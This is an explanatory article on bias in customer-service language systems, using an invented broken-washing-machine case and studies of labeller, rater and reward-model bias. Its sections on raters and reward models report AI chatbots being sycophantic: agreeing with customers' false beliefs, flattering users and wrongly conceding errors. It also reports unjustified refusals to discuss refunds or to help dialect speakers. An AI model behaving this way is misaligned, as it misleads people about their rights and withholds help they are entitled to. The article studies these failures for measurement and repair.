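# Bias in customer-facing language systems: its sources, its effect on answers and its measurement

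## What counts as bias in an automated answer to a customer?

A customer-facing language system is software that answers customers in ordinary language, by text or by voice. The term covers the chat window on a retailer's website, the automated voice on a bank's telephone line, and the shopping agent that compares products and places the order. Some of these systems follow a script that a person wrote line by line. Newer ones generally run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Such systems are now ordinary business. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks in the United States, and in a framework for its examiners the OCC (2026) lists customer service among banks' normal uses of the technology, next to credit decisions and fraud detection. (The framework's term is "Super Intelligence",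 the US government's new name for artificial intelligence of every kind.)

A customer-facing language system is biased if it systematically errs or favours some people or options over others. A bot that occasionally gets delivery dates wrong is unreliable, but it is biased if it makes these mistakes mostly for customers who write in dialect, or always in the company's favour.

### The path of one question

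In an invented case, a washing machine dies fourteen months after its owner bought it. The retailer's guarantee lasts two years and gives the customer a choice between a repair and a refund. She rings the helpline and says, "My washer's packed in, what can I do?" The right answer is that the guarantee still applies and she can have a repair or her money back. Designs differ, but in a typical modern system her question passes through about seven stages before she hears a reply.

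Speech recognition turns the customer's speech into text. Customers who type skip this stage. The later stages usually work from the transcript alone, so if the software writes "my watch is packed in", they treat the problem as one with a watch, even if the customer said something else.

The next step is intent detection, in which a classifier assigns the message to a category such as "fault", "delivery" or "complaint". The classifier may be a small separate model or the main language model. The category determines which documents and account records the system looks up, and sometimes whether a person takes over at once.

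Retrieval is a search of the company's documents for passages that the language model can use in its answer. Usually the software converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the search fails to match the customer's phrase "packed in" with "mechanical failure" in the guarantee, the model never receives the guarantee.

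The system adds the company's standing instructions to the retrieved passages. Someone at the company wrote these instructions before any conversation began, and customers normally never see them. They set the tone and the forbidden topics, and often the company's commercial preferences. A typical instruction might be "offer a repair before mentioning refunds."

The language model receives all of this together with the conversation so far, and generates a reply one word fragment at a time. This process usually involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A safety filter, which is another classifier, checks the customer's message or the draft reply and blocks whatever it scores as abusive, dangerous or off limits. For example, it might block an explanation of refund rights because it scores it as legal advice. Finally, a rule or a model determines whether to hand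 the conversation to a human agent, who often starts from a machine-written summary.

Small differences can add up along this path. Suppose each of the seven stages works 98% of the time for one group of customers and 96% of the time for another, and that any single failure spoils the answer. The first group gets a good answer 0.98⁷ ≈ 87% of the time and the second 0.96⁷ ≈ 75%, so a gap of two percentage points at each stage becomes a gap of about twelve overall. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that no stage repairs an earlier mistake. That is too pessimistic, since a good language model will often work out from context that the customer meant a washer. Still, because differences can build up across the stages, a test of the language model alone can miss most of what happens to a customer.

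Older scripted bots had fewer ways to go wrong than language models, and their failures were easier to see. Developers wrote a tree of questions and answers, and the software matched keywords or menu choices to a branch. Everyone who reached a given branch got the same words. Bias could enter through the keyword list or the choice of branches (for example, if nobody had written one for customers without a fixed address), but an auditor could print out every possible answer and read it. A customer whose wording matched nothing got "Sorry, I didn't understand that", which was annoying but made the failure clear, whereas a language model may produce a fluent answer to the wrong question. Scripted bots can still cause harm, though, and the OCC warns its examiners that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments can carry more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal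 text.

### Statistical, legal and social bias

People who argue about whether a chatbot is biased often use the word in different senses. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) separate its statistical, legal and social contexts in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Special Publication 1270 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

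In statistics, bias is systematic error, as opposed to random error, which averages out. If the true value is θ and the system's answer is θ̂, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, the average answer minus the true value. If a washing machine's guarantee lasts 24 months, a bot that answers "22" half the time and "26" the other half is noisy but has zero bias. A bot that always answers "12" has a bias of −12 months, even though it treats every customer alike.

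Bias in the legal sense concerns discrimination against people. Schwartz and colleagues summarise the two unlawful forms that US courts generally recognised at the time of writing. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. There was no uniform way to measure either. Federal appeals courts disagreed over whether a plaintiff must show that a gap between groups matters in practice as well as that it is unlikely to be due to chance. As a rule of thumb in hiring, federal agencies generally counted it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

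Social bias is an attitude for or against people because of a group they belong to, often in the form of a stereotype. A reply can be accurate and legal and still show this bias.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 work on computer systems is still a starting point for the field, use a stricter definition, under which a system is biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. The bot that tells everybody "12 months" is not biased by that definition, because it disadvantages no customer relative to another. It is biased by the broader definition at the start of this section, which matters when the company gains from the error. However, bias in the broad sense is not always unfair. Schwartz and colleagues point out that some bias is deliberate and useful, such as a shop's recommendations leaning towards what a shopper likes. Calling a system biased in this sense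 only describes a tendency, and showing that the tendency is unfair takes a further argument.

### Two bots with the same average

Bot A gives a wrong answer to 10% of questions, whoever asks. Bot B gives a wrong answer to 6% of questions from one half of its customers and 14% of questions from the other half. If both halves ask equally often, bot B's overall error rate is also 10%, so a company that tracks only overall accuracy cannot tell the two bots apart. Yet a customer in bot B's worse-served half is about 2.3 times as likely to get a wrong answer as a customer in the other half.

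The average is even less useful when the worse-served group is small. If that group sends a tenth of the questions, bot B's overall error rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 14% = 6.8%. This is well below bot A's overall rate, even though bot B serves the smaller group worse than bot A serves anyone.

How alarming the gap looks also depends on whether one counts wrong answers or correct ones. Bot B answers correctly 94% of the time for one half of customers and 86% for the other, so the worse-served half gets correct answers about 91% as often. That ratio is well above the four-fifths threshold, although that rule was designed for hiring and doesn't settle any legal question about chatbots. A company could truthfully report this ratio, while a critic could truthfully report that the same customers get wrong answers more than twice as often as the others (14% of the time against 6%).

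Bot A can still be biased despite its equal error rates. If all its mistakes understate the guarantee, it is biased in the statistical sense, and in the company's favour. Two groups with the same error rate can also suffer different harm, if one is misquoted opening hours and the other is wrongly refused refunds.

Comparing real error rates between groups has a further weakness, quite apart from the chance variation that statistical tests deal with: the groups may ask different things. Perhaps the customers with the 14% error rate own older machines and have harder questions. A paired test gets around this. The tester sends the same request twice, changes only one signal about the customer, and compares the answers. "My washer's packed in" goes in once under one name and once under another, or once in standard English and once in dialect, with the purchase date and the fault unchanged. If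 the answers differ consistently over many repetitions, the signal made the difference. (Because of the randomness in the model, a single pair proves very little.)

If the bot hides the refund from everyone, a paired test finds nothing, because both answers in every pair look the same. Any comparison of groups can also miss the exclusion of a disabled person. Schwartz and colleagues, discussing employment law, note that a system can perform equally well for broad groups on average and still exclude a particular person, since two people with the same disability may need different accommodations. For example, a voice line may handle most speech impairments but be unusable for a caller whose speech it cannot transcribe.

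### Misleading answers and the harm they do

A misleading answer leaves a customer with a false belief, whether through a false statement, an omission, an undisclosed slant or an unjustified refusal. A washing machine can serve as the example for all four.

"Your guarantee ran out after twelve months" is a false statement. If the bot says only "We can send an engineer on Tuesday", the reply is true but is an omission, because the customer will reasonably conclude that she can only have a repair. An undisclosed slant is subtler. The bot mentions both the repair and the refund, then recommends the repair as "best for you" when the real reason is an instruction to keep refunds down. The customer knows her options but is wrong about whose interest the advice serves. In an unjustified refusal, the bot replies that it cannot discuss refunds, although the answer is in the company's published terms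 and nothing about it is dangerous. The customer may hang up believing that she has no claim.

A refusal or omission misleads a customer if the missing information would have changed what she believes about her position. Not every refusal or omission does this, since a bot should refuse to read out account details to a caller who has failed the identity check, and a reply that included every clause of the guarantee would be useless.

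An answer may mislead all customers equally, but when it burdens some more than others, it helps to ask what kind of harm they suffer. Much of the research literature distinguishes allocative from representational harm, a distinction that *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) takes from earlier work by Solon Barocas and colleagues. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a refund, from certain people. Representational harm occurs when a system stigmatises or stereotypes them, as a bot would if it answered a dialect speaker in mock dialect or assumed that a woman's husband would be dealing with the plumbing. Suresh and Guttag observe that allocative harm gets most of the attention, because people can measure it and more readily recognise it as harm.

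Customer service needs another category besides these, the quality-of-service harm, which arises when a system works less well for some people than for others. A caller who has to repeat herself four times before the software transcribes "washer" has suffered this harm, even if nobody insults her and she gets her refund. The categories overlap, because some callers will give up on the third attempt and lose their refunds, although no log will record a denial.

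### NIST's categories and two rivals

Special Publication 1270 has the most convenient classification of the causes of bias, as opposed to its effects. Schwartz and colleagues divide bias in AI into three categories: systemic, human, and statistical and computational.

Systemic bias occurs when the procedures and practices of institutions favour some social groups and disadvantage others. This can happen even if nobody is prejudiced, as long as most people follow the existing rules. The category covers historical, societal and institutional bias, as well as services whose designers forgot disabled users, such as a helpline with no text alternative for deaf customers.

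Statistical and computational bias comes from samples that do not represent the population and from the way algorithms process data. It includes representation bias, where trends learned from one population do not hold in another; measurement bias, where the recorded label is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure; and error propagation, where one model's faulty output becomes the next model's input.

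Human bias is systematic error in human thought, usually from mental shortcuts. It includes anchoring (sticking too close to the first figure one sees), implicit bias (an unconscious attitude or stereotype that affects how a person handles information) and automation complacency (over-reliance on automated systems), as when a human agent accepts the machine's summary of a call without checking it. Schwartz and colleagues stress that telling people about their biases does not bring those biases under control.

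When NIST announced the document in March 2022, it used a picture of an iceberg, with technical bias above the waterline and human and systemic bias below, to argue that organisations reach for technical fixes and neglect the rest. That may well be right, but the document doesn't estimate how much each category contributes. It is based on a literature review, expert discussions, a workshop and public comments. Its glossary also gives "concept drift" and "emergent bias" separate entries with identical definitions.

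NIST appears not to have revised or replaced Special Publication 1270 since its release. The only changes on record are small corrections from later in March 2022, and in May 2026 the agency's catalogue page for Schwartz and colleagues still listed the 2022 publication and named no successor. NIST's *AI Research* (2020) page about harmful bias still calls the publication "a first step forward". However, the broader guide to which it belongs, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. The notice cites the action plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction does not mention Special Publication 1270, whose categories remain usable whatever the revision brings.

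Friedman and Nissenbaum's older scheme also has three parts. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's summary, preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. Emergent bias is the most useful category for customer service because it covers a bot that worked well for the customers its designers had in mind but fails when the company opens in another country.

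Suresh and Guttag classify bias by the stage of development at which it starts. The 2019 version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, defined six sources: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. The 2021 version adds a seventh, learning bias, for harm caused by choices made in training the model. Aggregation bias has no obvious counterpart in NIST's list. It occurs when developers fit one model to populations that differ, as when household and business customers mean different things by "my account". This is probably the best of these schemes for an engineer looking for the step to repair. It is less suited to asking why a company wrote the rule that the engineer is implementing.

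All these categories overlap, as one mislabelled complaint shows. The retailer pays people to sort old messages so that an intent classifier can learn from them. One message reads "youse sold me a dud and I'm sick of ringing", and the labeller files this complaint under "abuse". After enough labels like that, the classifier routes blunt messages in dialect to a polite dismissal, so those customers never reach the complaints team.

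If the labeller took the dialect for aggression, this is implicit bias, which NIST classes as human bias. The label "abuse" also mismeasures what the customer wanted, and does so more often for one group than for others, so it is measurement bias, which NIST classes as computational. If the labeller was only following company guidelines that count any message containing "sick of" as abuse, the bias is institutional, which NIST classes as systemic. Suresh and Guttag would also put the labeller's prejudice under measurement bias, because it causes harm when labels are being measured.

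There is no need to pick one diagnosis, but the diagnosis affects the repair. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, so she collects more records of women, and the model improves. Her co-worker finds that his hiring model scores women too low, and he also collects more examples of women. His model doesn't improve, because the labels are human ratings and the new ones carry the same prejudice as the old. The retailer could easily repeat his mistake. If it decides that the only problem is too few dialect messages in the classifier's training data, it will pay the same people, working from the same guidelines, to label more.

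## How do the people who label and rate answers put bias into a system?

Human judgement becomes training data mainly through labelling and rating. Labellers sort old customer messages for a classifier to learn from, as with the dialect complaint that ended up under "abuse". Raters read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

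A retailer that licenses its chatbot from a large developer usually controls the labels but not the ratings, which come from the developer. It can write its own guidelines for what counts as a complaint, but it generally doesn't know who gave the ratings or what instructions the raters followed.

### Labels for abuse and complaints

The best evidence on labels concerns abusive language and is several years old. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that researchers widely used to train abuse detectors. Paid online workers had labelled both. Sap and colleagues estimated how closely each tweet's vocabulary matched African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans though not limited to them. The closer the match, the more often the workers had labelled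 a tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that the workers had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in African American English, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. These figures assume the workers' labels were correct, so if the workers were too quick to call the dialect offensive, the real rate of false alarms was higher. The same classifier had better overall accuracy on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because the workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier rarely missed an offensive tweet. A company that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for dialect speakers.

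A correlation can't show whether the labellers misread the dialect, since the tweets might really have differed in tone. So Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text. Another group also saw the estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The share of African American English tweets that workers said could offend someone was 42.5% in the first group and 33.1% in the second. Both groups rated the same tweets, so the extra information or the instruction caused the difference. Some workers may have softened their answers to avoid looking prejudiced, though, and the difference doesn't show which group's labels were right.

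Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people rate 15 posts and another 173 people rate 571 posts. The raters' politics and beliefs were linked to how they rated African American English, but their race made no clear difference, so hiring more Black labellers might not have changed much. In the larger set of posts, conservative raters and those with traditional values found the dialect more offensive. These associations were weak. In the 15-post study, scores on a scale of racist beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation in how racist people thought the dialect posts were. The link between traditional values and taking offence at ordinary swearing was stronger (a correlation of 0.25), and it may matter more on a helpline, where "the bloody thing's died again" is a normal way to report a fault.

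These numbers may not hold for a retailer's helpdesk, because tweets are not customer messages and the 2019 classifiers were small and simple by today's standards. Abuse is also an unusually subjective category. A labeller's attitudes have less effect when deciding whether a message concerns a delivery or a fault, so intent labels are probably less biased. "Complaint" probably falls in between, because the labeller has to judge tone as well as content.

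### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Ratings go through more processing than labels do, and the processing can magnify a small lean. Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

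Developers work backwards from P, the share of raters who chose A, and fit the scores to match, which gives r_A − r_B = ln[P / (1 − P)].

Suppose two replies to the owner of the broken washing machine both correctly offer a repair or a refund, but one is in standard English and the other is in her dialect. If raters pick the standard-English reply 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The formula doesn't account for why raters chose a reply, so a preference for standard English raises the score just as better advice would.

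The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. If the penalty weight is λ, the training maximises the average score minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new model's answers depart from the old one's. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the solution (with β in place of 1/λ):

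new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/λ)

The odds of the standard-English reply against the dialect reply therefore grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/λ), so a smaller penalty weight λ produces a larger shift toward the reply the raters prefer. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. If the original model was equally likely to write either reply, the trained model writes the standard-English one 60% of the time with λ = 1, which exactly matches the raters, about 88% with λ = 0.2, and about 98% with λ = 0.1.

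The factor of 58 holds only under ideal conditions:

- The raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model fits them exactly, which would take unlimited data.
- Nobody rescales the scores afterwards. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling λ.
- The training reaches its optimum. Real training only approximates it.
- The two replies are alike in everything else that raters care about.

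Real shifts may be much smaller, but the same arithmetic applies to any feature that raters tend to prefer, and it is most worrying for mistakes that start out rare. Suppose the original model goes along with a customer's false belief 1% of the time and corrects it the other 99%, and raters prefer agreement 60:40. The same factor of 58, applied to the odds, would raise that 1% to about 37%.

### Do reward models mark down dialect?

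The 60% in the example is invented, and the evidence on real reward models is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The study used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English, then checked whether the better answer still scored higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down. In standard English, a reward model scored a sympathetic answer that suggested talking to a vet higher, but in the dialect version it scored a bare refusal to help higher. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to refuse dialect speakers more often.

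Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same text in the two dialects. On the machine-translated texts, all 17 models scored standard English higher, mostly by a wide margin. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. The translations are a likely reason for the contrast. Dialect speakers who checked some of the translation rules found that they preserved meaning well (4.69 out of 5) but sounded only moderately natural (3.01), so the reward models may have scored the translations lower because they were awkward. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because most were tweets with no question attached, and reward models normally score answers to questions.

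A 2026 follow-up, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found a smaller and less stable effect. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, always with the same correct answer. Eight models showed a gap, but the gaps were small and their direction depended on the task. Scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning. Yang changed only the dialect of the question, so the results are weak evidence of which dialect a chatbot will learn to write in, but they make a uniform penalty on dialect look unlikely.

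Neither study traced a score back to a rater, so the gaps may not come from anyone's attitudes. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the datasets used for preference training, and that shortage alone would be enough to make a reward model less accurate. The gaps also depend on the model that developers start from. In one family of reward models that Yang tested, the average gap favoured standard English when developers had started from a raw language model, and the dialect when they had started from a version already trained to follow instructions.

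Finished chatbots might lean towards standard English for similar reasons. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), most of the six models tested preferred a standard-English continuation even after a passage in African American English. Phi-4 did so 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 tended to prefer the dialect. The large amount of standard English in the original training text could explain this even if raters had no effect.

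Many developers now use language models as raters, which is cheaper but may not remove bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes models that scored tweets for traits such as intelligence and sophistication. The models gave the lowest sophistication score to tweets in African American English 2,576 more times than to tweets in standard English. The bias grew when the models compared two texts side by side, which is how preference ratings usually work.

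### Why agreement scores well

Raters may also lean towards answers that agree with the customer, which does more direct harm. Suppose the washing machine's owner writes, "I know the guarantee only lasts a year, so what would a repair cost?" One draft reply quotes a price and offers an engineer on Tuesday, while the other tells her that the guarantee actually lasts two years and she needn't pay. A rater with the retailer's terms at hand would choose the correction, but one without them may well find the first reply more helpful because it answers the question and doesn't contradict her. If enough raters do this, the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the chatbot learns to accept whatever customers believe about their rights, so the owner pays for a repair that should have been free.

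Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward it either because an agreeing answer feels more supportive or because they share the customer's mistake. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as when a helpline asks customers to give its bot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A customer who wrongly believes that her guarantee has expired has no way of knowing that she should mark down an answer that agrees with her.

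Early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants, all since replaced. When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. They used a language model to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Raters also tended to favor truthful answers. When the researchers optimized a chatbot more strongly for high scores, some kinds of sycophancy grew and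 others shrank.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of these changes. The episode is still the clearest public case of customer ratings making a widely used chatbot worse.

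### How much of it comes from the raters?

Measurements suggest that ratings contribute to sycophancy but are probably not its main origin. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. They counted how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, and subtracted how often they preferred the one that agreed less. The difference was +10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic's paid raters, +8.6 in votes from visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and +1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from raters in five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

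These gaps, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues call modest, weaken the simple explanation that raters just like flattery. But many of the pairs were ties. When these are excluded, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections, close to the 60% in the worked example. Training with a weak penalty could turn even that preference into a strong habit of agreeing if the reward model doesn't learn to tell justified agreement from unjustified.

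Reward models often score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored better and rarer on the others. Optimizing for the score can therefore make a chatbot more or less honest, depending on what the reward model has learned about that kind of question.

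*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming raters for sycophancy. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using the copies that developers had released after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. On a test of social sycophancy, such as validating users who were in the wrong, the average score rose from about 47% to about 78% while the models were learning to imitate example answers. Preference training then raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

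Raters may still be partly responsible. Larger models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had been through preference training themselves, so they could have passed on the preferences of earlier raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their results may not hold for larger models. Even so, a company that removed bias only from its preference ratings would probably leave much of the problem in place. Later training doesn't always make bias worse, and it has weakened some stereotypes attached to users' names.

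Recent chatbots differ widely in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude 4.6 Opus, more than 3,000 messages designed to invite unjustified agreement. The models' rates of unjustified agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A customer who sounds certain that her guarantee has expired is therefore less likely to be told it hasn't than one who asks whether it has. Placing a short profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate by about seven percentage points. This result is relevant to companies whose bots load a customer's profile at the start of every chat, although the study used synthetic profiles and deliberately difficult messages.

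### Choices that the design team makes

The team that designs a rating task decides who rates the answers, what the instructions say, and which messages go into the tests.

The choice of raters and instructions can reverse a result. On mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's visitors and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the two groups had different tasks. Chatbot Arena's visitors voted for the answer they liked, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values. The conversations also differed, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the gap comes from the raters.

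The wording of scoring guidelines also matters when the rater is a language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write guidelines for attractive-sounding values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guideline for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small model with guidelines that emphasised either one of these values or its opposite. For all 20 values, emphasising the value produced more unjustified agreement than emphasising its opposite, by about three percentage points on average. They had picked these values because they expected them to cause problems, and values picked at random increased unjustified agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, a customer service manager could easily write guidelines such as "be supportive" and "avoid conflict".

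A team's own habits are easiest to miss in its test messages. If ten colleagues write the test questions for a helpline, they will probably write them the way they talk. The bot may answer "My washing machine has developed a mechanical fault" perfectly, while nobody checks "my washer's packed in". Professional benchmarks have the same gap. Mire and colleagues found that the standard benchmark for reward models contained very little African American English, so they had to translate the benchmark into it. A developer who chose a reward model by its benchmark score would not have seen the four-point drop.

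The team also decides which results can stop a launch. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so the company launched it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good.

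### When raters disagree

Many researchers argue that some disagreement between raters is information rather than a fault in the data, and that averaging it away is itself a source of bias. The 60:40 split in the worked example could mean that every rater wavers between the two replies, or that 60% of raters always prefer standard English and 40% always prefer the dialect. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same gap of 0.41 in both cases. In the second case, a chatbot trained to the optimum gives the standard English reply 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer the dialect almost never get it.

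Majority voting on labels can also hide disagreement. Suppose three of five labellers file "youse sold me a dud and I'm sick of ringing" under abuse, and the two who know the dialect file it under complaint. The final label is "abuse", and the classifier's training data doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

Sap and colleagues argue that majority votes are inadequate for subjective categories, and point to methods that keep the variation in labellers' answers. The simplest is to train on the proportion of labellers who chose each label, so that a message might count as 60% abuse and 40% complaint. Another is to have the classifier predict each labeller's answer separately, so that the company can see who would disagree and decide afterwards how to combine the answers. They also recommend publishing the labellers' backgrounds and attitudes with the data. Attitudes matter because, in their own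 studies, splitting labellers by race alone would have missed most of the disagreement over dialect.

Not all disagreement should be treated this way, because some labellers are careless and some questions have a factual answer. If two raters disagree about whether a guarantee lasts one year or two, the company should look it up. Telling mistakes from differences in perspective can be hard, since it takes several labels per message and some knowledge of who gave them. The retailer also has to decide where to send a message that the classifier scores as 60% abuse and 40% complaint. It could pass anything below 90% to a human agent, which would spare the dialect speaker an automatic dismissal, though someone would still have to choose that threshold.

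## How do a company's rules and records put bias into answers?

A bot can understand every customer and answer exactly as the company intended, yet still be biased because the company's rule favours some customers over others. NIST calls this systemic bias, and it can occur without a prejudiced labeller or a faulty model. The bias comes from the company's rules, records or targets, which the software applies in every conversation. Automating an unfair rule can make its effects worse, because software rarely forgets a rule or makes an exception, as human staff sometimes do.

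### The leasing bot that turned away vouchers

The clearest case comes from renting in the United States, where a government subsidy called a Housing Choice Voucher (often known as Section 8) helps low-income households pay rent to private landlords. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a voucher, wanted to rent in a complex that the Harbor Group managed in Wheeling, near Chicago. According to Open Communities (2024), a local fair-housing charity, the AI leasing agent on the company's website told her that the company would not accept her voucher. PERQ, a software firm in Indianapolis, had supplied the agent.

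Richardson complained to Open Communities, which investigated 99 properties from February 2023, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (the charity itself says "over 100"). Open Communities reported finding a blanket ban on vouchers. On 25 September 2023, Richardson and the charity sued Harbor, PERQ and others in federal court. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) describes the software as "preprogrammed" and says it detected renters with vouchers, then told them about the ban. If that is right, the refusal was presumably a stock reply that somebody had written, not one that a language model generated.

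A ban on vouchers doesn't mention race, but according to the charity, Black people made up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, far above their share of the population. The lawsuit therefore argued that the ban discriminated against Black renters.

The parties settled in January 2024 through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce. Evanston Now, a local news site, quotes parts of it. Harbor agreed not to deny housing to voucher applicants solely because of their source of income. It also agreed to send Open Communities reports on voucher applications and denials in eight states for two years. PERQ agreed not to provide any client with a leasing bot whose replies violate the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher applicants. Both firms agreed to work with Open Communities on what the bot should tell people who ask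 about vouchers. The parties kept the financial terms confidential.

No court decided whether the allegations were true. Harbor and PERQ admitted no wrongdoing and said they had settled only to avoid the cost of more litigation. The lawsuit and the promises are documented, but the blanket refusals, Harbor's intent and the violation of federal law remain allegations.

If the charity's account is accurate, the bot correctly interpreted the renter's question and reported the landlord's policy, so a test that compared its answers with the company's documents would have found no errors. (New York City's MyCity chatbot had the opposite fault, since it told businesses to break the law, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026).) An audit of rejected applications might also have missed the problem, because a renter who hears "no vouchers" in the first minute probably never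 applies. Better training data would not have helped either, because the problem was the landlord's policy, which somebody had to change.

PERQ's promise may matter more than Harbor's because it covers all of PERQ's clients. A landlord's bad policy affects only its own buildings, but a vendor that offers every client the same stock reply can spread that policy to many landlords.

A similar settlement in Washington, DC, probably did not involve a chatbot. The city's attorney general and a civil rights group had accused several property owners and managers, along with the software company Entrata, of discriminating against voucher holders. DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Announces Resolution in Housing Voucher Discrimination Lawsuit* describes Entrata as a "third-party leasing call center" and does not mention a bot. The defendants agreed to pay $235,000 in total.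 Entrata also agreed to "hard code" its clients' policy documents, wherever the law protects source of income, to show that they accept vouchers. That remedy would suit a chatbot with retrieval just as well, since it answers from the company's documents as call centre staff do.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In a case like Richardson's, it would be disparate treatment if the bot turned away Black voucher holders but accepted white ones, or if the landlord adopted a voucher ban to keep Black renters out. Even without such a motive, a renter could claim disparate impact if the ban fell much more heavily on Black renters and the landlord could not justify it.

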